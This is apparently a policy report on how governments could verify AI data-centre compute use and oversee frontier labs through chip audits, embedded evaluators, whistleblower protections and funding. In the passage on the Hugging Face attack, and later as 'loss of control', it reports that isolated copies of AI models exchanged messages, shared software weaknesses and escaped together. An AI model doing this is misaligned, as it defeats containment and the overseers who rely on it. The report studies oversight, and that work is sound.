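| Detecting faked training | Limited experiments | Protection against new tricks and a method for reinforcement learning |
| Three-cluster re-run facility | Related devices from arms control and computer security | The facility itself |
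| Certificates from chips | A limited version | Chips that can withstand a determined attacker |

The 100,000-chip site in the storage calculation would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times what the simulation of the gateway could handle. Existing hardware can handle that rate if several devices share the work, so speed is probably not the hardest problem. Someone still has to build the gateway and let skilled attackers try to defeat it.

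### What an official would receive, and when

The system is designed to reveal very little. In Cankaya's version, the facility releases only the hashes of the records it checked, or only those of the suspicious records if it finds any. An official would need someone to turn that into a usable report. For the example site, a quarterly report might state that the operator listed 9 million chip-days and explained 8.91 million of them, and that all 92 re-runs passed. The unexplained 90,000 chip-days could supply about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

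The report could also divide the explained chip-days among training, internal research and customers. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the categories and on which figures to include, because each additional figure might reveal a secret.

A failed check would not by itself prove cheating. If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, the operator fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have described the work falsely or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then take more samples and demand more access. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation.

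Such a system could have checked a short event like OpenAI's pause fairly quickly. Suppose the operator of the example site had secretly continued a paused run on 30,000 chips for 11 days and hidden this with false records. Those records would account for 30 percent of the site's chip time, and nine re-runs would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If the facility could repeat short segments, the checks might take a few days. The re-runs would also test which model the chips had been training.

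Estimates of when these methods could be ready depend on what they cover. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought researchers could design and test one kind of secure processor to sit beside existing AI chips in less than two years. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast.

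A government with access to a site could probably have a chip count, committed records and staff interviews within months. A small pilot with taps and re-runs might follow in a year or two if someone paid for it. A system that could withstand a rival state would probably take years longer to build, and nobody seems to have a firm date for installing one at a frontier data centre.

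## Staff, access and legal powers: what officials need to use the information

An official who receives a verified quarterly report on a data centre needs much less technical knowledge than one who has to question the company. This suggests that verification would help most where governments have few AI specialists, but only with questions that somebody has already thought to ask. To notice anything else, governments need people who can look around inside the companies, and so far they have few such people and little legal right to send them in.

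### The case for a short, tested answer

Each time a government questions a company about its use of computing power, it needs an official with the expertise to word the questions well, judge whether the reply is plausible and follow up on any gaps. Three months later the figures are out of date and the work has to be repeated. If the official who understood the last reply has left, a successor may be unable to compare it with the new one.

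With a standing measurement, specialists do most of this work at the start. They decide once what to count, how to separate training from research and customer service, and how much unexplained chip time is acceptable. After that, the official gets the same few figures every quarter. At the example site, training might take up 45 percent of chip time, up from 30 percent the quarter before. An official without technical knowledge could see the change and ask why it happened.

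Similarly, households can read an electricity bill without understanding the meter, because a public office has tested its design. But that office employs engineers, and a government that relied on meters in data centres would need some too, to update the detectors, investigate failed checks and redraw the categories whenever training methods changed. Meters could help a team of three specialists do more, but a government with no specialists could not run the system or tell whether it still worked.

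### What a compute check would have missed at Anthropic

Officials want situational awareness as well as answers to fixed questions. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the ability to detect, analyse and put into context new AI capabilities and risks. The report says the government should have it early because many of the responses, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks or biological weapons, take a long time to build.

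A recent review of Anthropic shows how a compute check could miss an important change. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team examined performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

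METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

An official who followed only Anthropic's compute would probably have seen nothing unusual. Detailed chip records could have shown that the company finished training three new internal models between July and October, but not how much those models were helping staff build the next ones.

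METR's figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak because it comes from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI.

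Some of the questions also call for judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The two groups of experts disagreed about this despite having access to much of the same private data, so a chip count would probably not have settled it.

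Once someone has noticed such a change, officials can add it to their regular measurements. IFP, the think tank behind the proposed verification programme, suggests that companies publish how they divide their compute among stages of training, other research and serving customers, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. A verifier could check these figures against the job records, though it might be hard to tell whether a person or an AI designed an experiment.

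The attack on Hugging Face in July raises the same difficulty. IFP recounts that copies of OpenAI's models, which were supposed to be isolated, found ways to exchange messages, shared information about software weaknesses and broke out together. A verifier who checked only that the chips were running the declared tests could have approved the records without noticing the attack.

### Outside experts inside the companies

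The main alternative is to send in people who can investigate anything that looks odd. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

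Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers need access to more than the finished model. They used to test models mostly shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. The risk can also lie in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can examine those by testing the model alone.

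Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, at least on paper. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access to Anthropic and would publish its assessments. The 11-week review was a separate project that had started earlier. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

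Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator because Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. The two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

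OpenAI's four assessors work under different terms, and most of them examine a narrow topic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring systems | It sets its own priorities, but only within the agreed run and access |
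| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks from early December; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

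Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

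These restrictions weaken the main advantage of sending people, because an assessor who can talk only to approved staff about an agreed subject is much less likely to find something unexpected. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims. This makes the results easier to compare, but by itself it has the same limit as a compute check, because it starts from claims that somebody has written down. Evaluators also need time and permission to look beyond those claims.

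None of the published terms includes a full account of the company's chips. METR did examine training compute at Anthropic, so outsiders can get such figures, even though the public cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would give competitors a roadmap.

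There are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't justify withholding it from a government office that can protect it. Officials without access to the evidence currently read the same redacted document as everyone else.

### What companies share with governments

The American government has also relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Egan and colleagues report that xAI signed an agreement too, but found it unclear how much information xAI or Google had shared. Meta signed the White House Accord in September, but the accord does not appear to give CAISI any access, and it is unclear whether Meta has a separate agreement with CAISI.

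Both sides have benefited from these agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards. But officials learn little from pre-release tests about a company's compute or about models still in training.

Companies also have reasons to share less in future. A frontier developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability and regulation. Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, though later tests showed that several competitors' models did the same.

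Egan and colleagues want the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the 2024 survey, was the obvious legal basis, but Congress let its main powers lapse in September 2025 and had not renewed them a month later. Officials who expect to need information from companies in an emergency should find out beforehand which law would let them demand it.

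IFP proposes that CAISI place its own staff inside the companies to follow their major research projects, internal use of models and risk management. The government then wouldn't have to wait for outside evaluators to publish. CAISI's staff could also see commercially sensitive evidence without the company releasing it to competitors. But unless Congress made this access compulsory, a company could end it whenever it became inconvenient.

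### Employees as a source

Employees often learn of a problem before outsiders know to ask about it. In September, an engineer at OpenAI could have told an official whether the paused run was still going. The official could have seen that this mattered without understanding reinforcement learning, and a verifier could then have checked the tip against the chips' records.

American law only partly protects whistleblowers at AI companies. General whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, but a dangerous training run may be legal. California's SB 53 can also protect employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Chuck Grassley introduced it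 in the Senate and Jay Obernolte in the House in May 2025, and IFP was still recommending such protections to Congress in August 2026.

Employees have had reason to be cautious about talking to regulators. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that their contracts required them to tell the company when they communicated with regulators. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements after public criticism.

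In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI says all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. A law that protects reports to the government might not protect them, because the evaluators are private organisations.

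### Budgets and staff

Officials also need colleagues who can understand what companies and employees tell them. Egan and colleagues compared the funding of several countries' AI institutes in November 2025. The table adds the two American proposals:

| Body or proposal | Funding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–20 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million | Fiscal year 2026, after an initial $134 million |
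| EU AI Office | About $54 million | To begin operations |
| Canada's institute | About $36 million | One-off |
| CAISI under the CNAS proposal | $59.2 million | Per year |
| CAISI under the IFP proposal | At least $84 million | Per year |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the British money continues from year to year, while the European and Canadian sums were one-off investments, and the EU AI Office also enforces a law. The EU office employed more than 100 experts by late 2025, and IFP wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff. Even so, $84 million is only about 3 percent of what the chips at the example site would cost.

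By a rough calculation, a government would need about 17 people to run an expert review at each of six AI companies every quarter. This assumes that a review like METR's takes three people 11 weeks and that each person works 46 weeks a year. The 24 reviews would then take 792 weeks of work a year. IFP's proposal allows about $457,000 per member of staff, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, the team would cost around $8 million a year, which is 40 to 80 percent of CAISI's 2025 budget.

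Seventeen people is not many for a large country, so a lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. But those people need the right expertise. The highest salary in the relevant part of the government's 2025 budget request was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Governments can borrow staff from universities and publicly funded research centres, but Egan and colleagues warn that this cannot replace in-house expertise, partly because some of the work is classified.

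Verification might reduce the number of reviewers needed, but nobody knows by how much. A quarterly chip account is quick to read, but somebody still has to operate the re-run facilities, inspect the meters and investigate mismatches. The few researchers who now work on verification would also be among the first people governments and companies would want to hire.

IFP's proposed verification consortium would partly address this shortage, since companies would contribute engineers and hardware that the government lacks. Philanthropists could fund it without any government role, but IFP expects that rival companies will need government leadership to cooperate closely. The government would also know which claims an international agreement needs to check. But the companies would help design the tools used to check them, and would learn those tools' weaknesses. IFP wants intelligence agencies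 and other skilled attackers to test the pilot data centre, which should help if they are free to report what they find.

### Does a government need verification at home?

IFP itself suggests that governments may be able to enforce rules on their own companies by threatening legal action, without new technology. This is plausible because a court can order a company to hand over its records, and engineers questioned under oath risk prison if they lie.

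Rival states have no such power over each other. IFP thinks that if the United States and China wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It also worries that purely domestic limits could put American companies at a disadvantage. On this view, verification is mainly for states that distrust each other, and an official who only wants to supervise domestic companies should spend the money on lawyers and investigators instead.

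A recent lawsuit gives this view some support. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state did not need meters on the chips to bring the case. But these are still allegations, and the suit came about four months after the attack, which would be too late for a government that had to know within days whether a run had stopped.

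Legal threats also work only if the company thinks it might be caught. IFP compares spot checks on computation to tax audits, which deter cheating even though the authorities do not examine every receipt. The comparison applies as well within a country as between states, since tax authorities can prosecute people who lie and still carry out audits.

A company that slows down because a rival has promised to do the same has reason to want proof that the rival is keeping its promise, but it cannot subpoena the rival's records. It could complain to a regulator, who would then need a way to check the complaint quickly. A trusted check on both companies would let each keep its promise with less fear of falling behind.

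IFP therefore seems right that a government can start enforcing domestic rules now, without waiting for better ways to measure computing use. Law works reasonably well for duties that produce documents, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident. Verification can still be useful domestically, because law works less well for checking claims about what thousands of chips are doing this week. Neither will alert an official to a development that nobody is looking for.

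### Countries without a frontier developer

A small country usually has little leverage over OpenAI. The EU has more because the company wants to sell in its market, but a developer might leave a country of a few million people. If no developer is based there, the government also has no engineers to interview and no head office where it could place staff.

Expertise can help a government get access to foreign AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, let the UK AI Security Institute test their models partly because they find its advice useful. A smaller country could train a few specialists and offer them to a joint team. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and common guidelines.

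Some countries host data centres but have no frontier developer. Egan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Stargate building programme includes projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A host government controls permits and power supply, so it could require a chip count or a meter before a site opens. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in third countries, and any international verification scheme would have to account for this.

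However, each host country can see only the computing power within its borders. If a developer spreads its compute equally over ten countries, a full account from one country covers only 10 percent of it, and the developer could continue a paused run in any of the other nine. The host countries, including the developer's home country, would have to combine their results.

Verification may matter more to a country with no AI developers or large data centres than to the United States, because without it the country has to trust either the company or the government supervising that company. If the proposed re-run facility used three clusters, a small neutral state could perhaps supply the third. It would then have direct evidence that the checks had passed, but it would still need to hire or borrow people who could secure the equipment.

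### Overreach, leaks and false confidence

A government that can see how every large company uses its chips could misuse the information, for example by favouring politically connected companies or turning a narrow safety check into general control over research. IFP's criteria for good policy include avoiding a regulatory system that is prone to misuse, and it gives the concentration of power in a few companies as an example. IFP's own plan carries some of this risk, because CAISI would advise the companies, place staff in them and pay for some of their safety research, which might make it reluctant to criticise them.

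One remedy is for CAISI to run the measurements, under a law that limits what it may collect and use, while another agency enforces the rules. But dividing the work this way makes it harder to share information. Egan and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which different agencies held pieces of the warning and did not put them together. A law would therefore need to specify in advance which officials can see the results, and for what purpose. Egan and colleagues also propose quarterly reports to Congress on AI and national security, with public versions where possible, which would let legislators ask how officials use their access.

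Both investigators and meters can leak sensitive information. Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A meter that releases only a few totals exposes less than an investigator who reads internal documents. The usual precautions are to keep the documents on the company's premises, screen investigators, and make them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. A government could use similar rules, provided the company could not use them to choose its own inspectors.

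False confidence may be the hardest of these problems to avoid. A minister who reads that all 92 re-runs passed may conclude that the company is safe, even though the checks showed only that its records of chip use were probably accurate. An assessor's name on a report can also create false confidence, even if the assessor saw only one of twenty training runs.

A government's quarterly report could list on its first page the sites it did not cover, the records the operator withheld and the questions nobody examined. The new pilots offer a precedent. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.
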